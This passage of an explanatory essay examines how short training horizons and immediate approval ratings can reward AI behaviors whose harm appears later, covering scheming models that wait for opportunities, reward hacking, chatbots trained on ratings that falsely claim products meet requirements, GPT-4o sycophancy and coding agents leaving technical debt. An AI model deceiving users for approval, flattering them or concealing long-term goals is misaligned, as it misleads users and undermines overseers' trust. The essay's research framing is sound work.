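The late harm c does not appear in this expression, so the adjustment is the same whether c is 30 or 3,000. A favored behavior can also spread slowly at first, because the adjustment is about one twenty-fifth as large when the model takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts as when it takes it in half of them. If the model never tries the shortcut, training cannot reinforce it.

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) saw training favor a similar behavior in a simulated one-legged robot. The robot earned reward for moving forward, and each episode stopped after 300 steps. When the researchers included the remaining time in the robot's input, it learned to leap forward just before the limit. The leap added distance but would generally have made the robot fall if the simulation had continued.

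### A proof that a short horizon can mislead

In *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nidadala and Guthi (2026) prove that both kinds of failure can occur even with unlimited data and a perfect learning algorithm. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Developers often train such models on short segments because long episodes are difficult to learn from, and *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports that this improves performance on hard tasks.

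Their example of the favored case is a small game. Let H be a whole number that sets how far training looks.

1. The agent moves along a chain and makes a choice at each step from 0 to H, which is H + 1 choices in all.
2. A greedy choice earns 1 and a patient choice earns 0. Both lead to the next position in the chain.
3. The first greedy choice switches on a flag, which stays on until the end.
4. After the last choice, the agent loses M if the flag is on and nothing if it is off. M is greater than H + 1.
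5. Training adds up the rewards from step 0 to step H, so it leaves out the loss of M.

An always greedy agent scores H + 1 in training, the highest possible score, but its full total is H + 1 − M, which is negative. An always patient agent scores 0 on both measures and has the best full total. For example, if H is 49 and M is 80, the greedy agent scores 50 in training and −30 overall. Since M can be arbitrarily large, the behavior that scores best in training can be arbitrarily bad overall.

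The proof does not depend on Nidadala and Guthi's assumption that the recorded attempts are mostly greedy. It compares two ways of adding up rewards, so it applies equally to an agent that gathers its own experience. It does require that training not estimate what happens after step H and that every segment begin at step 0, because a segment of the same length that began one step later would include the loss. The game is extreme in that one greedy choice causes as large a loss as fifty.

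In the example of the ignored case, an agent first goes left or right and has no further choices. Going left earns a reward of 1 at the very end, and going right earns 0. The training segments begin after the first choice and stop before the outcome, so they are identical for both directions. No method that relies only on those segments can reliably pick the better direction. The same result holds in a third example, where two separate routes look alike in the learner's simplified description of its surroundings until after the segments end.

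A short horizon is safe if it ranks behaviors in the same order as the full total. In the shortcut example, any cut-off after step 55 meets this condition, even though it may leave out most of the harm. Nidadala and Guthi argue that good benchmark scores cannot establish that the condition holds, though they do not oppose short horizons in general. A short horizon can also be a safety measure. *MONA* (2025) proposes training with a discount factor of 0 so that an agent does not learn to hack its reward through a multi-step plan.

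### How later consequences can still affect training

The cut-off is not always as strict as the formula suggests, partly because an algorithm can estimate what would have happened next. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on software for building training environments, distinguishes termination, when no further reward is possible, from truncation, when the episode ran out of time. After truncation, the algorithm can add an estimate of the reward still to come. Pardo and colleagues used this method to train the one-legged robot on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

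But the estimate has to come from experience. At step 50 of the shortcut example, it could include the later harm only if other episodes contained such harm, perhaps because they began in a project where someone had already taken the shortcut. The algorithm would also have to detect the signs of the shortcut. Such an estimate can discourage harm beyond the training horizon without extending the horizon, as a reviewer's forecast of an outage can. Many language-model setups make no such estimate. In *Arctic-SWE*, for instance, running out of turns counts as failure.

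Selection between models can also give weight to later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a game in which an agent cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. They set the discount factor to 0, so the training objective gave the later loss no weight. As expected, agents trained with a basic method nearly always defected.

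The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, agents often learned to cooperate, partly because this selection can favor agents whose earlier cooperation has raised their current reward. Agents also cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly receives a reward of 0 after cooperating and −0.5 after defecting, so cooperation can appear just as good.

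Krueger and colleagues counted cooperation as a failure because they wanted agents that ignored the future. The same effect could be useful against late-onset harm, since it lets later harm influence which agents survive. But the game has only two actions and a delay of one step, so it is weak evidence about harm that appears months later. *Scheming AIs* also cautions that this kind of outer selection may be much weaker than direct changes to a model's weights.

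Repeated retraining can have a similar effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) discusses recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. Even if each round of training is short-sighted, a company that keeps retraining the system on long-term measures may push it toward long-term results. The paper suggests the effective horizon may be the longest one in those measures. For example, if a company tracks whether users return within 90 days, consequences over that period could shape the system.

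### What the formula leaves open

The formula describes which behaviors training encourages within the episodes it covers. If those episodes end at step 50, it does not determine what the finished model will do at step 51, because many different tendencies can earn the same reward up to that point. For example, one agent might take shortcuts everywhere and another only when it expects the job to end soon, but the two could behave the same way in short training episodes.

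In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Training does not directly push it to care about anything after the ten minutes, but it need not remove such a concern either. Training does penalize the model for giving up coins within the ten minutes to get more later. Carlsmith offers this as an argument, not an experimental result, and he is unsure how models will represent time. A model might learn a limit in clicks or tokens that has no fixed relation to hours or days.

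This uncertainty could make late-onset harm either more or less likely than the arithmetic suggests. Before reward training begins, a language model is trained on a lot of text about neglected software, and it may maintain a project carefully even without being rewarded for it. If the harm is of the ignored kind, reward training doesn't directly affect that habit. If it is of the favored kind, reward training discourages the habit, but the model might still keep it in jobs that look different from the training tasks.

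Nidadala and Guthi's proof has the same limit. It identifies the best-scoring behavior in a game built to separate the short total from the full one, and it doesn't involve a trained language model. Real training often stops before reaching the best score, and real tasks may allow the early gain without the later harm.

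## Where training differs from natural selection

The weighting formula comes from the way reinforcement learning works, so it doesn't depend on research on ageing. Biology adds an explanation of how harmful traits arise, spread and persist when late consequences count for little, but only some of that explanation applies to AI training.

### One network instead of a population

Natural selection acts on a population. Mutations produce variants at random, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. Reward training usually has a single set of weights. The algorithm estimates how a small change to each weight would affect the reward, then adjusts all the weights together. The closest thing to variation is the differences among the model's attempts at a task, which all come from one network.

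Training adjusts a model's weights directly, which is far more precise than natural selection among mutants, but only at increasing the reward. Suppose the ticket assistant could work just as fast while keeping a list of overdue updates for its human colleagues. Training could reach that version in small steps if the list raised the score, but nothing pushes the weights toward it if the list has no effect on the score.

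Training with a fixed horizon also gives exactly zero weight to anything that happens after it, whereas natural selection late in life is often weak but not zero. Williams's idea that a second gene might partly suppress the late damage relied on that remaining selection. In training, harm that occurs past the horizon can't itself prompt even a partial correction.

Mutation accumulation applies less well to training. New harmful mutations arise in every generation, so a lineage gets steadily worse once selection stops removing them. Training has no comparable source of random damage. If reward never depends on how a model handles old projects, its skill with them stays roughly where earlier training left it, unless training for something else changes the weights that skill depends on. Flaws in that skill can therefore persist without building up.

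Antagonistic pleiotropy is harder to test in a trained model than in a worm. Researchers could weaken a single worm gene, *daf-2*, and watch lifespan rise and early fertility fall. A learned habit usually involves many weights, each of which also contributes to other behaviors. Removing the habit may change many of those behaviors too, making it harder to show that one disposition causes both the early reward and the late harm.

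### What grows old

An animal ages because its body deteriorates, but a model's weights don't change unless someone retrains it. For a model, "age" therefore has to mean either the length of the current run or the amount of persistent state that earlier work has left behind. An agent may be 500 steps into a project that began this morning, or on its first step in a code base that other agents have neglected for two years. The ticket assistant's outage depends on the age of the code base, and hardly at all on the length of the session.

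Kirkwood's disposable soma theory is the closest biological match, with the code base corresponding to the body and skipped updates to skipped repairs. But an animal's offspring start with young bodies, while a new copy of the assistant inherits the same code base with every overdue update. The company can, however, hire an engineer to make all the overdue updates, which would be like making an old animal young again.

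### Random endings

In biology, slower population growth can cancel the effect of extra deaths that affect all ages equally. Training has no equivalent of population growth. The developer sets the number of episodes, and stopping one early does not make late rewards in the others count for more.

Random early endings therefore reduce how much late harm counts in training. If each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode, training favors the coding shortcut from the earlier example, even though some episodes could run for all 200 steps. Software crashes could have this effect without anyone choosing a short horizon.

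### Selection by people who can look ahead

Unlike natural selection, training is run by people who can anticipate late harm. Developers can penalize a skipped update because they expect it to cause trouble later, lengthen the training episodes, or retrain the model after an outage. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection.

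Selective breeding is a better comparison, but it does not remove the problem, because a breeder's foresight helps only with the traits the breeder thinks to check. Researchers who bred fruit flies from old parents got flies that lived longer. Those who took eggs only from young flies also bred deliberately, but their choice gave no weight to survival in old age.

Hendrycks doubts that human choice makes AI development much different from natural selection in practice, because competition pushes companies to choose whatever keeps them competitive. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since systems vary, new ones resemble earlier ones (retention), and some spread more than others (differential fitness). Retention doesn't require copying, only that developers reuse designs and data. He expects selection to produce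 selfish AI systems, meaning ones that spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend to.

Two of his points apply to late harm. He imagines companies removing human checks after an AI has gone months or years without needing correction, and he warns that it may be too late to select against an agent's traits once people depend on it. A habit that takes two years to cause harm would pass a one-year trial, and the company might then give the agent more work and less supervision. The market would then be rewarding the habit before its harm appeared, as a short training episode does.

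The strongest reply to Hendrycks is *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich. They note that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals. In their view, Hendrycks's conclusion depends on selection being blind, but AI is still domesticated, meaning that people control which systems get copied and developed further. Competition also does not always make a technology more dangerous, since aviation and nuclear power became safer over the decades. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because people have also bred dogs to fight. They also share Hendrycks's fear of AIs that copy themselves and compete without human supervision.

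This is a good reply to the prediction that AI will become selfish, but it is less reassuring about late-onset harm, which doesn't require selfishness. Passengers and regulators notice a plane crash at once, and investigators can usually trace its cause. An outage after two years of skipped updates is much harder to connect to the assistant that skipped them. Boudry and Friederich themselves compare AI developers, who understand little of what happens inside their models, to early plant breeders, whose potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

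### The case against evolutionary analogies

Some critics would drop evolution from the discussion. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) responds to people who expect AI abilities to leap suddenly and safety methods to fall behind. These people often cite human history, in which abilities increased sharply within a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

Pope argues that this leap had a cause that AI training lacks. By his conservative estimate, a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, all that learning disappeared at death. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of it, knowledge could advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Developers already spend most of their computing power on training one large model, so they have no comparable untapped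 reserve.

Pope also rejects using human behavior as evidence about how trained systems act in new surroundings. People often argue that evolution shaped humans purely for reproduction, yet humans use contraception, so training an AI may go just as wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later made this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Pope objects that people today did not learn in the ancestral environment and then move to the modern one. Each brain learns afresh in its own surroundings, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than one model before and after release.

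From this he concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind an evolutionary event, and AI development lacks that mechanism, we should not cite the event even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from historical comparison, and that skeptics do not propose it elsewhere. This is a fair objection to banning illustrations, but it does not weaken the case for checking whether AI development has the mechanism.

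The comparison with ageing meets that demand better than the analogies Pope attacks. It doesn't depend on brains that learn during life, since some plants and bacteria age too. Its main mechanism, the low weight of late consequences, is also present in training. But anyone can work out that weight from the training setup itself, which makes biology less useful as evidence. Biology is more useful as a source of hypotheses, and the fly experiments suggest testing them by changing how late selection acts and seeing whether late failures change too.

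### Good and bad habits both carry over

A gene can stay inactive for decades and then act because the body has changed. A model with fixed weights responds to its input, so its behavior late in a run extends what it learned to do in similar situations during training. Pope expects that training a model on a behavior in one situation mainly makes similar behavior more likely in similar situations. He gives this as a reason for optimism, but it also applies to bad habits.

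Suppose a developer rewards the ticket assistant for reporting failed tests truthfully in ten-minute tasks. The assistant may well stay truthful in a month-long job, because a failed test looks much the same in both. *Scheming AIs* suggests how this could happen without the model thinking about time. A model might care that each answer is honest without caring what happens afterwards, and that goal would apply however long the job lasts. Developers already rely on short training to prevent distant harms. They train chatbots in brief conversations to refuse to help build a bomb, and they want that refusal even if the bomb would not go off for ten years.

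Neglect of upkeep can carry over in the same way. A ticket in the sixth month resembles the tickets in training, so the assistant handles it as it handled those and again skips the upkeep. The harm can occur without any change in the assistant's behavior. If habits learned on short tasks did fade in long runs, the neglect might fade along with the honesty.

The two habits can also interact. If an assistant skips an update but honestly reports doing so, the company has months to act.

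*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that, if the analogy with evolution holds, AIs should be much more likely to do what training selected them for. That would be a reason to expect a model to keep closing tickets, but not to expect it to do upkeep, which training never selected for. Experiments are needed to find out how far either habit extends, because a long run may differ from a short one in ways that affect the model's behavior.

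### Goals that reach past the episode

Late harm has a rival explanation, in which the system behaves well because it is waiting. Carlsmith argues that this kind of scheming has three requirements:

1. The model understands that it is in training and what the training rewards.
2. It cares about results after the episode ends.
3. It concludes that scoring well now will give it, or other AIs, more power to bring about those results later.

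He describes two ways a model could come to care about the more distant future. A long-term goal might arise by itself, since goals need not have time limits. An AI trained to do science might come to want to understand as much about the universe as it can, and then realize that scoring well for now serves that aim. Or training might turn a short-term goal into a long-term one, because the long-term goal gives the model a motive to score well.

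One objection to the idea that training could stretch a model's short-term goals into long-term ones is that training changes weights in tiny steps, and each step would have to raise the reward. Carlsmith compares the model to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. A tiny change to the connections in his brain would not make him devote himself to the distant future. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously but does not think it settles the matter, because similar intuitions once led people to doubt that eyes could evolve.

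Training penalizes long-term goals when they lead a model to earn less reward, so developers can train against these goals by offering the model a choice between reward now and a larger gain after the episode. This works best before the model understands its training, because afterwards a model with long-term goals may choose the immediate reward as part of its plan to achieve them.

Scheming might also fail as a strategy. Training could keep changing the model's goals despite its good scores, and the extra reasoning could hurt its performance. Carlsmith still gives a gut estimate of about 25% for the chance of scheming if developers use basic methods to train a model on varied, long, real-world tasks, and the model is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than humans.

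### What the two explanations predict

A model can learn a rewarded habit without meeting any of Carlsmith's three requirements. The simulated one-legged robot learned to leap just before its time limit because the leap earned more reward. It did not plan beyond that limit or know that it was being tested.

High scores in training don't show which explanation is correct. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes predicting which patterns of thinking training will favor by working out what actions a pattern would lead to and how much those actions would help the pattern keep its influence once the model is in use. Very different motives can do equally well by this measure. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* names three families: motives that aim at this influence or at something close to it, schemers that want the influence for some further purpose, and "kludges",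 which are mixtures of other motives that happen to produce the right behavior. The ticket assistant's habit would fit most easily into a kludge. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that motives that produce identical behavior in training can lead to radically different results in deployment.

The two explanations differ in what they require and in what an observer should expect to see:

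| | Rewarded habit | Goal beyond the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for later | Not needed | Needed |
| Awareness of training or testing | Not needed | Needed |
| Behavior over time | Much the same from the first day | Changes when a good opportunity appears |
| Why the harm is late | Damage takes time to build up | The model waits |
| What a short test can reveal | The habit, if someone looks for it | Possibly nothing unusual |
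| Simple models | Can have the problem | Unlikely to have it |

A model that understands its training is not necessarily waiting. Carlsmith also describes models that have this understanding but want only the reward for the current episode. Such a model might skip upkeep because upkeep earns no reward, without caring about the outage that follows. If a takeover of human institutions would take at least six months to become possible, such a model would have no incentive to work toward it in shorter episodes.

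The explanations also have different implications for longer training episodes. If the behavior is a rewarded habit, longer episodes help as long as they bring enough of the harm within the training horizon. Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes also make a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, partly because it gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, though he admits that part of this is a hazy intuition. He suggests shorter tasks as one way to reduce the risk of scheming. Even if changing the episode length worked, it wouldn't show which explanation was correct, because a model that was waiting would also do the upkeep once upkeep earned reward.

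## Rewarding approval before the outcome is known

The value of advice depends on what happens after someone follows it, so a chatbot can learn a harmful habit if people score its advice before they know the outcome. Much of chatbot training relies on such scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the chatbot to score well with the second model.

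### How a rating can reward false hope

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three in stock has it. The chatbot can see the specifications, but the shopper can't.

1. The chatbot claims that one of the televisions has 8K resolution.
2. The shopper now expects to get the right television and decides to buy it.
3. The shopper rates the conversation. The television hasn't arrived, so the rating can reflect only how the conversation went and what the shopper expects.
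4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers like this one.
5. The television arrives without 8K resolution, but the rating is already final.

An honest chatbot would have told the shopper that no television in stock was suitable. The shopper would have avoided a bad purchase, but might have given a lower rating after leaving with nothing. A chatbot can raise this kind of rating by finding a better option or by exaggerating how good an option is, and exaggerating works even when no option is good. In the earlier notation, the higher rating is the gain b, and the bad purchase is the harm c, which falls beyond the training horizon.

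The incentive exists because the shopper can't check the claim. If the shop's page listed the resolution, a false answer would probably lower the rating.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the problem as a difference between two estimates of how much the user will benefit. The "foresight value" depends on what the user believes after the conversation, while the "hindsight value" depends on a simulator's model of the world, which developers can keep separate from the conversation. A chatbot can raise the foresight value just by changing the user's beliefs, but it can raise the hindsight value only by changing what the user does. The researchers therefore proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome before they give their rating.

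### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the adviser saw a table of three options with eight features each, some marked as unspecified, and the user had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, chose an option or none, and judged which of two conversations was better. Each task had 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

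In the standard version, the simulated user judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight version, it first learned about the outcome, such as whether the product met its requirement. The researchers also measured "true utility", which the adviser never saw:

- Choosing nothing scored 0.
- Choosing an option that failed the requirement scored −1.
- Choosing a suitable option scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price of the chosen one, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1.

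As Llama-2-7B was trained on immediate ratings in the shopping task, average satisfaction rose to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of the simulated users must have bought something that failed their requirement. Training with hindsight raised true utility to 0.18. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

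These shopping figures come from a method in which the model keeps producing new answers and receives a score for each. With a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons, training on immediate ratings did less damage, with a true utility of −0.51. This may be because a model that can try new answers has more chances to discover which exaggerations raise its score.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. Before training, Llama-3-8B answered 57% of questions correctly on one part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognize made-up information. After training on immediate ratings from the shopping task alone, it answered 50% correctly, compared with 58% after hindsight training.

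The researchers then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person had a requirement, chose which questions to ask, and read answers the model had produced in advance. They decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

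| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings could hardly have told the two models apart, even though one gave much worse advice. But the nearly equal ratings mean that real people gave the misleading model little extra reward. The strong early reward appears only with simulated users, while the human study is good evidence of the later harm.

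Of the research on chatbots, these experiments come closest to meeting the three conditions for a rewarded behavior with late-onset harm. Training on immediate ratings made the behavior more common, and moving the rating to after the outcome made it less common. The same false claims could both win approval and cause bad purchases. However, participants learned the outcome only moments after their first rating. The models were also small and much weaker than current ones, so the experiments don't establish how strongly a leading chatbot would learn the behavior from a broader mix of rewards.

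### Why a flawed simulator can still help

Simulated outcomes are useful only if the simulator's errors don't create a new incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues argue that the errors need not create one, because they don't depend on what the chatbot told the user. If the simulator sometimes wrongly shows that a television has 8K resolution, it does so whether or not the chatbot was honest, so the error doesn't reward the chatbot for lying.

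In one test, the researchers replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B, the same model they were training as the adviser. Its predictions were less accurate, but true utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

The argument requires the simulator to be independent of the conversation. If the simulator treats the chatbot's claims as true, the chatbot can raise its score by misleading the simulator as well as the shopper. Independence removes that incentive, but the chatbot can still gain from the simulator's errors. For example, if the simulator consistently overrates one brand of television, the chatbot can raise its score by steering shoppers to that brand.

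The simulation also has to extend far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, stopping there changes the estimated difference between two courses of action by at most:

γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor and R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward in one step. If R is 2, the error from stopping after 50 steps is at most about 0.09 when γ is 0.9, but could be as large as 120 when γ is 0.99. The proof also assumes that raters choose the better outcome more reliably as the difference between outcomes grows. It doesn't bound the error from a simulator that predicts those 50 steps wrongly.

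A simulator can easily predict whether a television will have the right resolution, because the product's specifications list it. Predicting how a year of relationship advice will affect a marriage would be much harder.

### Flattery as a rewarded behavior

Flattery can win approval even when no purchase is involved. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean a model's tendency to agree with or affirm a user even when doing so goes against the facts or good judgment.

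The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but most other tests looked good and a small group of users seemed to like it. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

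This is good evidence that a reward for approval can contribute to flattery, but it isn't a clear case of harm that appears late. The flattery was obvious within days, and OpenAI's accounts don't measure its lasting effects on users.

The timing of ratings can also favor flattery. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, reports that people usually give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, when polite and flattering remarks are common. They often don't rate early clarifying questions, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups tends to score long answers higher than questions about what the user means. The developers did not train directly on these predictions, but still used them to help rank candidate answers.

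Researchers disagree about how much flattery comes from reward training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for such training to increase flattery: flattering answers must be more common among a model's high-scoring answers than among all its answers. If 20% of all answers flatter the user but 40% of the highest-scoring ones do, training should make flattery more common.

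That condition may often fail. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human ratings and finds that preferred answers are, on average, only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. Ties are common, and raters often prefer agreement most strongly where it is appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy mainly to earlier stages of training, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. If so, the early-reward condition holds less strongly for flattery in general than for the false claims in the shopping experiments. Reward training could still preserve or strengthen a habit that it didn't create, as OpenAI believes happened with GPT-4o.

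### Weeks of warmth and agreement

Randomized trials offer the best evidence on how flattering or friendly chatbots affect people over time. Because researchers assign the chatbots at random, differences between the groups are unlikely to result from lonelier people choosing friendlier chatbots.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. They set the warmth with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Participants talked with their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

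In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging over time and the cold ones more engaging. Participants never rated the warm versions as more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in AI training overestimate how much people will approve of warm behavior in the long run.

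People became more attached to the warm versions even as those versions lost much of their appeal. Users of warm versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for AI companionship. In 23% of all participants, attachment grew while enjoyment fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. However, the overall rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, so it may partly be a reaction to the coming loss of daily access.

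Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect the personal conversations replaced something more beneficial rather than doing direct damage.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested agreement more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a version of GPT-4o that supported their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot had up to 12 conversations about personal decisions. Many topics involved a questionable choice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so agreement could cause harm.

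Users of the agreeable version ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They were also almost as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people, and the researchers detected no change in intellectual humility or in how well people felt others understood them. The shift toward asking the chatbot for advice appeared early, rather than developing over weeks, and persisted.

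In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles and choose one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one. People who chose it tended to feel it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to cite useful advice.

Together, the two experiments show that the same behavior can win immediate approval and do slight harm over several weeks. The researchers produced the behavior with instructions, so the experiments don't show whether training would have rewarded it. The British trial, which used a steering vector, doesn't show this either.

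Other studies suggest that repeated use matters, but not always harmfully. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated use had a larger effect on how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it than whether it had personal information about them. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* examined emotional dependence in a four-week experiment with 981 people. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that people in that experiment who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, became more dependent. This is a correlation, because the experiment did not assign participants' levels of trust.

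Habit alone also does not prove harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial that assigned 183 people to talk with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

Evidence over a longer period is less reliable. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But the study did not assign people to use the service, so users whose social lives were already getting worse might have turned to it more. Also, 63% did not return for the second survey, although the researchers adjusted for this.

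### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Small effects might add up if people use chatbots for years, but a large field experiment found that they accumulated little over two months. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

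Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make users have an openly persuasive conversation.

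The covert chatbot both hid its aim and had to wait for the subject to arise, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. Hiding the aim may weaken persuasion. In a shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), more than half of participants chose a sponsored product even after a warning that the chatbot would promote certain items. When the chatbot was instructed to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7%. The political chatbot's small effect is also only indirect evidence about flattery, because that chatbot argued against its users, whereas a flattering one agrees with them.

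Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that months of slight influence will cause large harm. Influence can fade between conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of one open conversation remained a month later. If about 40% remains after each month and the fading is steady, roughly 80% remains after each week. Equal weekly nudges would then never add up to more than about five times the effect of the first. The limit would be higher if fading slows with time, and there would be no limit if the effects never faded, as with a skipped software update, which stays skipped until someone installs it.

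## Coding agents and the costs left for later work

When a change meets an immediate need but makes later work harder, programmers call the extra work technical debt. The term goes back to a 1992 report by the programmer Ward Cunningham.

Software is unusually well suited to studying late harm. Researchers can copy a project, give the same agent the same later task on two versions of the code, and score the results with automatic tests, without waiting months. They need such experiments because tests cover only the behavior that someone thought to check, so a change can pass every current test and still make later changes harder.

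Pan and colleagues distinguish two problems left for later work. Code debt is code that works but is hard to build on. Inherited test failures are faults that the tests for earlier tasks already detect when the next task begins. Better-structured code would reduce code debt, but reducing inherited failures requires catching faults before anyone builds on them.

### The same task from two versions of the code

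To separate the two sources, Pan and colleagues built a benchmark called SWE-Maintain from the histories of 50 Python projects. It contains 100 sequences of three tasks, each taken from a real change such as a bug fix or a new feature. The changes are small, with a median of 17 lines. The agent receives a written instruction for each task, and hidden tests check its work.

The researchers replayed the developers' own changes in order and kept a sequence only if the tests for earlier tasks still passed after every change. They dropped a few tests that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. So if an old test fails during the experiment, the agent's code is responsible.

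An agent attempts the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code that contains the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from code that contains its own attempts at them. Each task begins in a fresh session, so only the code carries over. Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, with two models each, which gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

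Agents did worse on later tasks when they worked from their own earlier code instead of the developers' code, in all ten combinations of system and model. On average, they solved about 46% of later tasks from the developers' code and 40% from their own, a drop of 5.6 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction. The drop also grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third, when the code contained two of the agent's changes instead of one.

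The drop was 14.0 points when success also required every test from earlier tasks to pass. No combination kept everything working through all three tasks in more than 24% of its sequences. When an agent succeeded from both versions of the code, it used only about 3% more tokens when starting from its own version, so the main effect was more frequent failure rather than extra work.

### Failures the agent inherited

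Pan and colleagues then divided the later tasks according to whether the agent's own code already failed an earlier test before the new task began:

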